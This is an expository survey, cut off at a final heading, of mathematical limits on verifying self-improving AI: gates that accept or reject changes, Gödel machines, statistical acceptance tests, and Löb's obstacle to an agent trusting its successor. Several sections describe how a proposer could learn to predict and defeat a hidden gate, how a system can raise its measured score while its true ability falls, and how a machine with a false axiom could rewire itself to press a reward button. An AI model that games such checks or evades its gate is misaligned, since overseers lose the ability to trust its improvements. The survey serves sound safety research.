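The gate V always gives the same answer to the same question, and q can run V's code. Real gates often lack one of these features, so the theorem might seem not to apply to them.

Randomness does not let a gate decide anything new. Suppose a gate tosses coins and only has to be right with probability at least 2/3 on each pair of programs. If it halts however the coins fall, it has only finitely many possible runs on each pair. A deterministic program could simulate them all, calculate the probability of acceptance, and accept if that probability is at least 1/2. This program would be a sound and complete deterministic gate, and no such gate exists. Randomness can still keep a proposer from predicting a particular decision.

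Keeping the gate's code secret does not make the guarantee true either. A proposer that cannot see the code cannot deliberately build a program on which the gate fails, but such a program still exists. Moser and colleagues therefore treat secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker. That may be enough in practice, since a failure on a program that nobody proposes does no harm. The defence weakens as the proposer learns from acceptances, rejections and reviewers' comments, which can let it predict the gate's decisions without seeing the code.

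A gate with memory might record the candidates it wrongly accepted and block similar ones. But at any given moment its memory is fixed, so it works like a gate without memory, and some program defeats it. Adding that program to the record lets the gate reject it, but a different program then defeats the updated gate.

Adding more AI reviewers does not change the result, because a programmer can combine a proposer, several reviewers and the rules for passing messages between them into a single program. Gumbau Mezquita considers a tower of AI supervisors, each checking the one below, and argues that the top supervisor always lacks a certificate. But the proof assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself in ways that could break the property it is supposed to protect. Engineers could avoid this by preventing the supervisor from modifying itself.

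Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor must be at least as powerful as the system it checks. This is plausible if the supervisor has to work out the system's behaviour on its own, but it does not follow if the system must supply a proof, because a short, simple program can check a long, difficult proof.

### Human judgement

The theorems apply to gates that are computer programs and always halt. Moser and colleagues say the theorems do not constrain a gate that consults a person, because it is not such a program, and they call this "a design lesson rather than a loophole".

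Although the theorem does not cover people, they may have the same limit as programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can, including a quantum system. If this applies to brains, a human reviewer with a deadline is in principle another randomised gate, and will also fail on some program.

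Nobody could write that program today, because it would need a complete simulation of the reviewer. But most human reviewers would fail to understand a million lines of tangled code even if it contained no trick.

Human judgement is more useful as a source of information. People can report what they want from a system and how well it has worked in use, and this information may not be available from any test the gate can run. People can also refuse to decide and ask for a version that is easier to check, although a program could do that too.

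### Search with time limits

Engineers usually put a time limit on a test and stop after a set number of attempts. Moser and colleagues prove that a correct search is possible under these conditions if "correct" refers to the bounded score, which measures how well a program does within a fixed time limit. On the crude test, a program's bounded score is 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise.

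The search needs a time limit for running each program, a limit on the number of proposals, and a time limit for producing each proposal. It works as follows:

1. Run p for at most T steps and record its bounded score.
2. Produce the next proposal, and skip it if the generator takes too long.
3. Run the proposal for at most T steps.
4. Return it if its bounded score is higher than p's. Otherwise go back to step 2.
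5. Answer "none found" when the limit on proposals runs out.

Every stage has a step limit, so the search always halts. It returns only programs with a higher bounded score than p. If the generator produces all its proposals within the limit and at least one has a higher bounded score, the search finds one. With a hundred proposals and a limit of a million steps both for producing each proposal and for running each program, the search simulates at most 201 million steps, which a modern computer can do easily.

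The limits can be any numbers the searcher can calculate from p and the generator before it starts, so a system could allow more time in every round. The impossibility result applies again only when the score depends on behaviour beyond every limit set in advance.

The self-referring candidate q now fails because it runs out of time. To decide what to output, q has to run the whole search, which takes more than T steps because it includes simulating q for up to T steps. q therefore has no output after T steps, so its bounded score is 0 and the search does not select it. With more time, q would finish the search, find that it was not selected, and output 1, so it is a real improvement that the search misses. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because the search computes the bounded score correctly and that score differs from the true one.

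Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, independently drew a similar division. They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself. Whether a change is an improvement is undecidable in general, but the program can evaluate what happens within the limit. The limit is necessary because Kleene's theorem applies only to rules that always produce an output, and an unlimited simulation might never end.

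Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that a system needs this ability to simulate itself to keep improving without human help. Their construction shows that such programs exist, but not that self-improvement requires one.

The bounded search also works for agents that act in an environment, under stricter conditions. The agent must have a finite number of possible actions and observations, a fixed number of turns and a time limit on each turn. The probabilities and rewards must be computable fractions. A program can then calculate an agent's expected reward by checking every possible course of events. With ten possible observations per turn and a hundred turns, however, there could be 10^100 courses of events, far too many to check. If rewards can be arbitrary real numbers, the question of which of two agents has the higher expected reward may be undecidable, because no program can always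 tell whether two computable real numbers are equal. A gate can avoid this problem by accepting a new agent only when it can confirm that the agent's expected reward is higher by some minimum margin.

Another way to restore guarantees is to restrict what the system can propose. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet some chosen standard. But they argue that engineers could build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations that have been proved to be aligned. Melo and colleagues would also require every such system to halt.

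Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting the systems to finite, halting ones does not remove the problem. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list exactly the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so no general method can certify a system across all possible finite configurations. However, a gate only has to test one particular system, which is decidable in principle if the system is finite.

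### Rising bounded scores and falling true scores

A search that is always right about the bounded score can still make a system worse. Moser and colleagues show this with a series of updates that involves no self-reference and no attempt to fool the gate.

Suppose there are ten tasks. The bounded score counts the tasks a program solves within the time limit, and the true score counts all the tasks it solves, however long it takes. The original program solves every task just after the time limit, so its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 10. In each round, the new version solves one of the slow tasks immediately but gets another one wrong.

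| Round | Solved in time | Solved late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all five updates. By the end, the system has lost half its ability, even though its measured performance rose with each update.

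This kind of decline is limited because every task solved in time also counts towards the true score, so the true score can never be lower than the bounded score. With ten tasks, the bounded score can rise while the true score falls for at most five rounds, because by then the two must have met. This gives little protection at the start, though, when a single update could make one task fast and the other nine wrong. The gate would accept that update because it raises the bounded score from 0 to 1, even though it cuts the true score from 10 to 1.

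Whether the system has become worse depends on what people use it for. If a late answer is useless, as it might be in a self-driving car, the final program is better than the original. The example matters most where a slow answer is nearly as good as a quick one, as in much of scientific research.

Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting the system with a longer limit. A limit long enough to include the late answers would reveal the drop immediately. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer learned when these longer tests took place. The example also depends on the test marking every answer correctly. If a program can get credit for wrong answers, its bounded score can exceed its true score, and the lower limit on the decline no longer holds.

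### When safe and unsafe changes look alike

A gate can fail for reasons other than undecidability. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that classify each proposed change as safe or unsafe based on some of its measured features. If safe and unsafe changes overlap on those features, a gate that accepts some safe changes will sometimes accept unsafe ones too.

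Let δ be the chance that the gate accepts a change if it is unsafe, and let t be the chance that it accepts a change if it is safe. Scrivens uses a standard inequality,

t ≤ C × δ^β

where β is between 0 and 1, and C and β depend on how the safe and unsafe changes overlap. Over an endless series of proposals, the total of all the δs has to stay finite to keep the overall risk under control. The total of all the ts has to grow without limit, or the system will eventually stop improving.

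These demands usually conflict. Suppose δ is 1/n² at step n, which keeps the total risk finite. If β is 3/4, then t is at most C/n^1.5, so the total of t over all steps is finite too. The same argument applies whenever δ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1, provided that the safe and unsafe changes overlap enough. If δ shrinks more slowly, as 1/(n ln² n) does, a gate may be able to meet both demands.

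Over a limited number of steps, limiting the risk can still mean rejecting most safe changes. Scrivens considers a million proposals and a total risk of 1, meaning that the gate would accept one unsafe change on average if every proposal were unsafe. If every proposal were safe, and the averages for safe and unsafe changes were one standard deviation apart on the gate's measurements, the best classifier would accept only about 87. A gate that never accepted an unsafe change and accepted half of the safe ones would accept 500,000.

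Such a gate is possible if it verifies changes instead of classifying them by appearance. Suppose engineers know that a system's current settings are safe by a certain margin, and have a limit on how quickly its behaviour can change as the settings change. Any change small enough to stay within the margin must then be safe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a gate of this kind accepted about 35% of the safe changes. Its guarantee depended on an estimate of how quickly the model's behaviour could change. Scrivens obtained an unconditional guarantee only when the gate dealt with far fewer settings.

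An intelligence explosion may not need an endless series of improvements. If a hundred or so decent-sized steps would be enough, as Chalmers suggested, the size of each accepted change matters as much as the number of changes.

### Whether an agent can certify its own generality

Moser and colleagues describe their impossibility theorems as worst-case results. The theorems rule out a single procedure that always halts and is right about every candidate. They do not imply that self-improvement is impossible, or that nobody can build a useful gate for a more limited setting.

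Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses Rice's theorem to argue more broadly that an agent cannot certify that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Plans for recursive self-improvement that depend on such a certificate would therefore be "ill-posed".

Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a performance measure and a resource budget. The budget limits computation, memory, time, training examples and tool use. To count as AGI, an agent must meet nine conditions, including doing well on most tasks, learning new ones quickly, combining its skills and having a realistic idea of how likely it is to succeed.

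An agent can therefore count as AGI for one mix of tasks but not for another. That is reasonable, and it means a claim of generality should specify the tasks. Majumdar's proof does not establish the further claim that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can remove an agent's AGI status. If the definition allows an agent to fail on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 1%, it loses that status only if the change raises its failure rate by more than four percentage points.

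Under this definition, whether an agent is AGI depends only on its behaviour. Some agents are AGI and others are not, so Majumdar applies Rice's theorem and concludes that no program can decide which agents are AGI. Majumdar infers from this that no agent can decide whether it is AGI itself.

That last step does not follow. The formal result concerns a procedure that gives the right answer "over all admissible agents", but an agent certifying itself needs the right answer only about itself. A particular agent might be able to prove that it meets all nine conditions even if no general method exists.

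The use of Rice's theorem is also doubtful, because its proof relies on programs that may never halt, and Majumdar considers only agents that stay within a resource budget. If the list of tasks is finite and meets the conditions for the bounded search, a checker can run an agent on every task until it finishes and then calculate whether the agent meets the definition, so the question is decidable.

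The theorem fails even with infinitely many tasks if the budget is a fixed number of steps. An agent that can take only a million steps can read only a limited amount of any task. If the tasks use a finite alphabet, such agents can behave in only finitely many ways, and a finite table could list which of those ways count as AGI. The question is decidable even if nobody knows how to fill in the table, because decidability requires only that a correct program exists. The question could be undecidable if the budget grew with the size of the task, but Majumdar's definition uses a fixed budget.

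Fox raises a related objection to a 2021 argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that nobody can guarantee control of intelligent machines in general, because doing so would solve the halting problem. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether traits such as being intelligent, moral or contained are decidable for a machine. These traits may still be undecidable, but showing this would need a separate argument.

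A weaker limit remains. Majumdar gives the certifier the same budget as the agent, and an agent cannot simulate everything it might do in a million steps if it has only a million steps for the simulation. The self-referring candidate runs out of time for the same reason. But Majumdar's definitions also allow a separate budget for certification. With a large enough one, an agent could try 10,000 randomly chosen tasks and estimate its success rate to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence. This estimate would not be a proof, though it is usually the best evidence developers have.

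Self-improvement does not require certifying that a program is general. Majumdar accepts that an agent can improve on the tasks it observes. A system can repeatedly run two programs on the same tasks and keep the better one without establishing whether either is general.

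## The Gödel machine, which changes itself only after a proof

A self-improving machine can keep out bad changes by accepting only those it can prove useful. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system that follows this rule in *Gödel Machines* (2003), which he revised until 2006. The machine may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

### The parts of the machine

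The software starts with two programs that run side by side. The problem solver reads inputs from the world, produces outputs and collects rewards. It can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for rewrites of the software and for proofs that they are worth making.

The proofs start from axioms stored in the software, which cover:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the contents of memory;
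- the starting software, which can contain its own description for the same reason that a program can print itself;
- the environment, where the axioms may only narrow the possibilities to a set of probability distributions;
- the rewards for certain inputs and the costs of actions and computation;
- the utility function, usually the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life;
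- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

The searcher builds and edits its proofs with six instructions. For example, one adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. No instruction can add a line that doesn't follow, so checking a finished proof is trivial. Another instruction reads part of the machine's memory and records the contents as a theorem with a time stamp, which lets the machine reason from what it has observed, including inputs from the world.

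### Why the machine compares a change with further search

Before it makes a rewrite, the machine must prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. The software contains a single bit, the switch, which starts at 0. The target theorem states that, at some time t in the near future,

utility if the switch is 1 > utility if the switch is 0

The theorem includes a time t because checking takes time, and the result must still apply when the machine acts on it. If the machine finds a proof early enough, it sets the switch to 1, waits until t has passed, and then transfers control to the program that carries out the rewrite.

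If the switch stays at 0, the machine carries on as before, still searching for other rewrites and making any it can prove useful. The right-hand side therefore already includes the value of whatever that search would find later.

Suppose one rewrite would raise the machine's reward from 10 to 11 a day but delete the proof searcher, while continued searching would find, after a week, a rewrite worth 20 a day. A greedy rule would accept the first rewrite. But if the machine has at least eight days left to run, the target theorem for that rewrite is false, so a machine with true axioms could not prove it.

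Schmidhuber gives the same answer to the worry that a good first change might lead to destructive later ones. Later rewrites affect total reward, so a proof of the target theorem has to take them into account. Löb's theorem raises the question of whether a machine can prove such things about its own later reasoning.

### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" for any utility function that can be written formally. Here "globally optimal" means that making the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. The proof is short because the target theorem already states more or less the same thing.

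The comparison is only with what this machine would otherwise have done, given its searcher and its resources. There may be a far better program that the searcher would never have found. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever change. It still holds for a machine that never proves a target theorem and so runs its original software for its whole lifetime.

The theorem needs the axioms to be sound, at least where they bear on the rewrite, because consistency is not quite enough. An axiom might wrongly state that pressing a certain button brings a reward, without contradicting any other axiom. The machine could then prove that it should rewrite itself to press the button constantly.

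If the machine pressed the button and recorded a punishment, its theorems would contradict each other, and from that contradiction it could prove any target theorem. Schmidhuber points out that axioms about probabilities avoid some of this trouble, because an event with a probability below 1 can fail to happen without contradicting them.

### Improvements that the axioms cannot prove

Schmidhuber acknowledges the machine's main limit, which is that even with unlimited computing power it "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". He has also said that the design is no more powerful than a Turing machine. He doesn't think the need for proof should worry anyone, because people cannot do much without a proof either. This is hard to accept as stated, since engineers constantly adopt changes they have tested but not proved. The machine could do the same to some extent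 by proving that a change has a higher expected utility given some test results, but it would need axioms that specify how much the results count as evidence.

If the standard for improvement is demanding enough, a machine with sound axioms must miss infinitely many improvements. Suppose the current program sometimes gives wrong answers, and a new program counts as an improvement if it never does. A simple program can list all the provable improvements by going through every proof in order of length and printing each program that a proof shows to be free of errors.

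No program can list all the true improvements:

1. For any program m, let q be a program that, on input n, first runs m for n steps. If m has halted by then, q gives a wrong answer. Otherwise q gives the right one.
2. So q is free of errors exactly when m never halts.
3. A complete list of error-free programs would therefore yield a complete list of programs that never halt.
4. Another program can list the programs that do halt, by running all programs in parallel.
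5. Anyone with both lists could find out whether m halts by waiting for it to appear on one of them. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The list of provable improvements must therefore leave out some true ones. If it left out only a finite number, a programmer could add them by hand and get a complete list, so it leaves out infinitely many. New axioms would make the list longer, but the same argument would still apply.

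The result depends on how one scores programs. It does not hold for the crude score that Moser and colleagues use, because improvements on a program known to score 0 can all be listed.

As with the program built to defeat a gate, the machine may lose nothing by missing these programs. If it can prove that an ordinary routine giving the same answers as q is correct, it can use that routine instead.

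### A useful change that the machine would refuse

The machine can miss a real improvement when a faster method depends on a fact that its axioms cannot prove. For example, a machine whose mathematical axioms are those of PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers all eventually reach 0.

Suppose the machine must determine, for any given starting number, whether the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Software that could ever answer wrongly scores 0. Other software scores higher the faster it answers. (Schmidhuber's design allows worst-case goals of this kind.) The current solver computes the sequence and answers "yes" when it reaches 0. For a starting number of 4, this takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps. A proposed rewrite answers "yes" immediately.

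The rewrite is correct for every starting number. But to prove that it scores higher than the current solver, the machine would have to prove that "yes" is always the right answer. That is Goodstein's theorem, which the machine cannot prove, so it keeps the current solver and goes on computing.

This example depends on the machine's axioms and its goal, however. A machine with the axioms of set theory could prove Goodstein's theorem and accept the rewrite, although there would still be other facts it couldn't prove. Even the PA machine could accept the rewrite if its goal were a high average score. For any fixed limit, PA can prove that every sequence starting below it reaches 0. If larger starting numbers are rare enough and the penalty for a wrong answer is limited, the machine can prove that the gain on the smaller numbers outweighs any possible loss on the rest. It can then accept the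 rewrite without proving Goodstein's theorem.

Schmidhuber replies to Rice's theorem in a similar way. The theorem is about behaviour on infinitely many inputs, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

### How many useful changes could be proved

Schmidhuber gives no figure for the share of useful changes that a machine could prove useful, and says that it depends on the task and the axioms. Some proofs should be easy, because the machine only has to show which of two utilities is higher, without calculating either. For example, a short proof may be enough if a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to carry out.

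Changes to learning systems are much harder to prove useful. Suppose a machine that classifies photographs could lower its learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a neural network. Whether this helps depends on what the photographs look like, and nobody knows how to write axioms that describe them in enough detail. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) notes that proof-based frameworks leave open whether a learner will still do well on new data after it modifies itself. In cases like this, the machine lacks facts about the world and would lack them even if arithmetic were complete.

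In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) object that the machine can never get beyond what follows from its starting axioms. This slightly overstates the problem, because the machine can also record new observations as theorems, though it cannot gain a new mathematical principle that way. They would let a system adopt a new framework without proof if the framework preserves the old one's validated reasoning and settles a question that the old one could not. They accept that the new framework might be inconsistent.

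The time needed to find proofs is an obstacle even where proofs exist. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10^34. If such a program needed one second to find the proof, the search would take about 10^34 seconds, more than 10^16 times the age of the universe.

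Schmidhuber calls this search optimal because the delay is a constant factor that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* classes the Gödel machine with brute-force methods that are optimal in theory but not feasible in practice. That assessment is right for a blind search, but a searcher that had learned which steps tend to work could be much faster, and the optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher. With a good enough searcher, the main difficulty would be writing true and useful axioms about the world.

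### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to turn the design into working software. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) knew of no earlier full implementation and found three problems with the original specification. The specification summed future rewards by time step, which was awkward to program. The target theorem mentioned the switch but not the rewrite that the switch would trigger. The specification also left unclear how the machine should store its knowledge of the environment and its own remaining lifetime.

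They dealt with all three by having the machine represent the instructions it is about to run. The revised target theorem directly compares running the rewrite at time t with running the existing software. The calculation always uses the current utility function, even when the rewrite would install a different one. Otherwise the machine could justify any change by giving itself a goal that the change satisfies. This rule also protects a bad goal, and Steunebrink and Schmidhuber warn that a badly chosen utility function leads to a poor program.

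They also argued that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is harmless. The searcher might take half the computing time, but a machine twice as fast would make up for that.

Two years later, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink said he considered the problem of self-inspection solved. His system, Sleight, gave a program about 50 million chances a second to examine itself on an ordinary desktop computer. He was still working out how to describe the system's rules of operation inside a program that the system runs, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle.

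It was also uncertain whether existing theorem provers would work, because they usually assume that the thing they reason about does not change, while a Gödel machine's prover is part of the running program it has to reason about. Steunebrink was also working on a different system that learns from experience, and he expected people would have to test and correct such systems as they grow, much as schools do with children.

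Other difficulties held up the project before it got far enough to encounter a change that was an improvement but could not be proved to be one.

### Statistical confidence in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, relies on tests alone. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps a strict gate on changes but replaces the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The test is meant to keep the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement below a chosen level, such as 5%, however long the system runs.

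To do this, the system divides the 5% among its tests. One schedule allows test number k an error probability of

0.05 / (k × (k + 1))

which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The whole endless series adds up to 5%. If each test is valid, the chance of even one false acceptance is at most 5%.

Later tests are stricter and need more data, but the amount rises slowly. According to a formula from Wu and colleagues, about 2,400 paired comparisons are enough for the first test to have a 90% chance of accepting a change that raises the average score by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The thousandth test would need about 6,300. The size of the improvement matters much more, because halving it quadruples the data required.

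A system that can't collect more data will eventually stall. If the evidence from each test can make a change at most B times as likely to be accepted as a useless one, the expected number of accepted changes over the system's lifetime is at most 0.05 × B. Scrivens's limit on classifiers comes from a similar conflict between keeping total risk finite and improving forever.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on the settings of a numerical integration program, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A gate that checked only eight examples accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. The statistical gate accepted no such changes in any run, and its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the quick check, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. When the program had to meet a stricter accuracy standard, the quick check made no mistakes either, so the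 statistical gate added evaluations without any benefit.

In simulations with noisier effects, the lifetime limit gave slightly worse final results than a separate 5% limit on each test. It prevented some false acceptances, but nearly all of these were of changes that had no effect, and its stricter tests rejected more of the useful changes.

The method has also worked in a short test on a real neural network. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and let the system propose new learning rates. The system accepted the first proposal, which raised accuracy on a separate set of images from 65.4% to 77.4%. A Gödel machine would have needed a proof about photographs to make that change. The system rejected the next proposal, which seemed to gain 0.4 percentage points during development but gained nothing on fresh draws. Two decisions are too few to show how the method performs over a long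 series.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, relax the standard further. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, rather than trying to prevent every one. The tests can therefore become less strict as the system accepts more changes, because one bad change in twenty is a smaller share than one in two. A language model also picks out proposals that look promising, and the gate uses more of its error allowance on those.

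Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on AI agents that edit their own prompts, memory and tools, using two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems. With a gate that accepted any change that raised the test score, 45.6% of the accepted changes were inferior. TRUST reduced this to 2.8% and had the highest average final score of the methods compared.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing test questions inflates later scores. It also allows small losses, which can add up. With a tolerance of one percentage point, twenty accepted changes, each within that tolerance, could lower the agent's score by almost twenty points.

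Statistical gates also don't compare accepting a change now with searching for a better one, as Schmidhuber's machine does to avoid being merely greedy. A change can pass because it raises the current score, even if it makes later improvements harder to find. The system in *Statistical Gödel Machines* is not allowed to rewrite its own gate, its test data or its record of how much risk it has used. Changing those rules would need a separate argument, because a test under the old rules does not justify replacing them. Schmidhuber's machine may rewrite even its proof searcher if it first proves that the new one will serve its goal better.

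## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A Gödel machine's new proof searcher would make further changes based on its own proofs, so before installing it, the machine needs some reason to expect those proofs to be right. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that a machine that relies only on proof has trouble finding such a reason, even if its successor reasons exactly as it does. They called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

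According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" itself when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. More generally, a property tiles if an agent that has it will want its successors to have it too. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether acting only on proof is a property that tiles.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Suppose an agent controls the valves of a water tank, and its goal is to keep the tank from ever overflowing. It reasons in a theory T and takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal. It considers handing the valves to a successor that uses the same theory and the same rule but finds proofs much faster.

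Building the successor is an action too, so the agent needs a proof that the tank will be safe if it goes ahead. The natural argument is short:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action keeps the tank from overflowing.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever action the successor takes, the tank will not overflow.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code, though it must also show that the tank is safe if the successor finds no proof and does nothing. The second step is the reflection principle for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle for a statement only if it already proves the statement. To complete the argument, T would have to prove that every action open to the successor keeps the tank from overflowing. One of those actions is to open all the inlets and close the drain. A sound theory cannot prove this is safe, so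 the agent cannot approve the successor.

The agent would have the same trouble trusting an exact copy of itself, so the trouble does not come from a defect in the successor. Many formal models of agents avoid the problem by assumption. For example, the definition of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, assumes that its future versions will choose well. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to describing agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that such agents must reason about themselves as physical systems with parts that can change.

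### The same obstacle in the Gödel machine

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied an agent with three parts. A fallback policy specifies a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted "suggester" proposes an alternative, with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise.

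A human designer can see that this agent will do at least as well as its fallback policy, because it either uses the fallback or has a proof in T that its action is no worse, and whatever T proves is true. The agent cannot give the same argument for a successor built the same way, because it cannot assume that whatever T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T could prove this for the claims the successor relies on only if T already proved that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make that fallback the worst policy available.

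Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is close to a special case of this design, in which the fallback is to keep running the same machine. Fallenstein and Soares found that this causes two difficulties. The machine cannot prove that a successor using the same theory is reliable, for the reason just given. It also has trouble with the other half of its target theorem, which compares rewriting with not rewriting.

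If the machine does not rewrite itself, it will keep acting on proofs in T, and it cannot prove that T is consistent. If T were inconsistent, the verifier would accept any action that came with a proof exploiting the contradiction, and the suggester might happen to propose the best possible action. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

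Some rewrites could still pass. For example, a machine near the end of its lifetime, with no time left to check another proof, only has to compare what two fixed programs would do. The obstacle also does not contradict Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which covers only the rewrites the machine makes.

### Why the agent cannot check each action in advance

The agent would not need the reflection principle if it could work out exactly what the successor will do and prove for itself that each action is safe. This might be practical for a successor that only chooses between three valve settings, but it is not for one much more intelligent than the agent, because the agent would have to do the successor's thinking first.

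In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares discuss how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. If it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as intelligent as they are. The Vingean principle, named after Vernor Vinge, is that an agent must be able to trust a smarter successor without predicting its actions in detail.

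LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it would play to win. In the formal models, the agent likewise proves only general statements of the form "every action the successor takes will be safe", without naming particular actions.

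Under the Vingean principle, an agent can still check proofs as they arrive. Since proofs are easier to check than to find, an agent that stays in charge could ask its successor to justify each action before taking it. The obstacle applies to an agent that must approve its successor once, before the successor has found any proofs.

### Adding the missing principle

The obvious repair fails. It adds an axiom to the agent's theory stating that everything the theory proves, including what it proves with this axiom, is true. Self-reference makes it possible to write such an axiom, but the resulting theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. An agent that used it could prove that any action was safe.

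A less direct repair fails just as badly. It lets the agent take any "acceptable" action, where an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. By this definition, T proves "if T proves that the action is acceptable, then it is acceptable". Löb's theorem then implies that T proves any given action acceptable, so the agent could even open every inlet and close the drain.

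Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show that the trouble goes beyond formal logic. An agent wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. It can press the button now or do nothing, in which case it will face the same choice a moment later with the same code. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will still get pressed. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it does nothing. Its later selves reason in the same way, and the button never gets pressed.

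The argument depends very little on how the agent works, as long as it trusts its later self's reasoning enough. A penalty for delay would prevent this particular failure, because waiting would no longer be as good as pressing the button at once.

An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has no such trust, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC avoids the paradox. A good solution has to let an agent approve a sensible successor without letting it put off acting forever.

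### A chain of weaker theories

A theory cannot prove its own reflection principle, but a stronger theory can. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic. Let T1 be T0 with the added axioms that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 extend T1 in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T3 can then approve a successor that reasons in T2.

| Generation | Theory | Theories here that it can prove reliable | Proves Goodstein's theorem? |
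|---|---|---|---|
| First | T3 | T2, T1 and PA | Yes |
| Second | T2 | T1 and PA | Yes |
| Third | T1 | PA | Yes |
| Fourth | PA | None | No |

The fourth generation can no longer prove, for example, Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA can prove this for any particular starting number, and can also prove that it has such a proof for every starting number. An agent using T1 can add the premise that PA's proofs are correct and conclude that every sequence reaches 0. An agent using PA lacks that premise, so it cannot draw the conclusion.

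The first three generations could therefore accept the fast program that answers "yes" for every Goodstein sequence, while the fourth, meant to be the most advanced, would have to reject it. An ancestor that had already proved Goodstein's theorem could pass it on as an extra axiom, but could not do the same for theorems it had never thought of.

Starting with a stronger theory allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, an agent that starts with T7 can rewrite itself only seven times this way. A theory that combines T0, T1, T2 and all the rest can prove each of them reliable, but its successor must use a particular one, such as T1,000,000, which allows only a million more rewrites. Logicians can continue the series beyond this combined theory, labelling the theories with infinite numbers called ordinals, but the number of rewrites is still finite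 because every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends.

In practice the countdown could be extremely long. If the agent started at level 10^100 and rewrote itself every nanosecond, it would still have nearly all its rewrites left when the last stars burned out. A successor with a weaker theory might also prove far more in a given time because it was faster. The chain is therefore a poor argument that self-improvement must stop. It is still unsatisfying as an account of trust, because each agent has to give up some of its reasoning power only to make its maker's proof possible. Fallenstein and Soares, who used ZFC as the lowest theory, did not find the solution satisfactory.

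### Two constructions that avoid the descent

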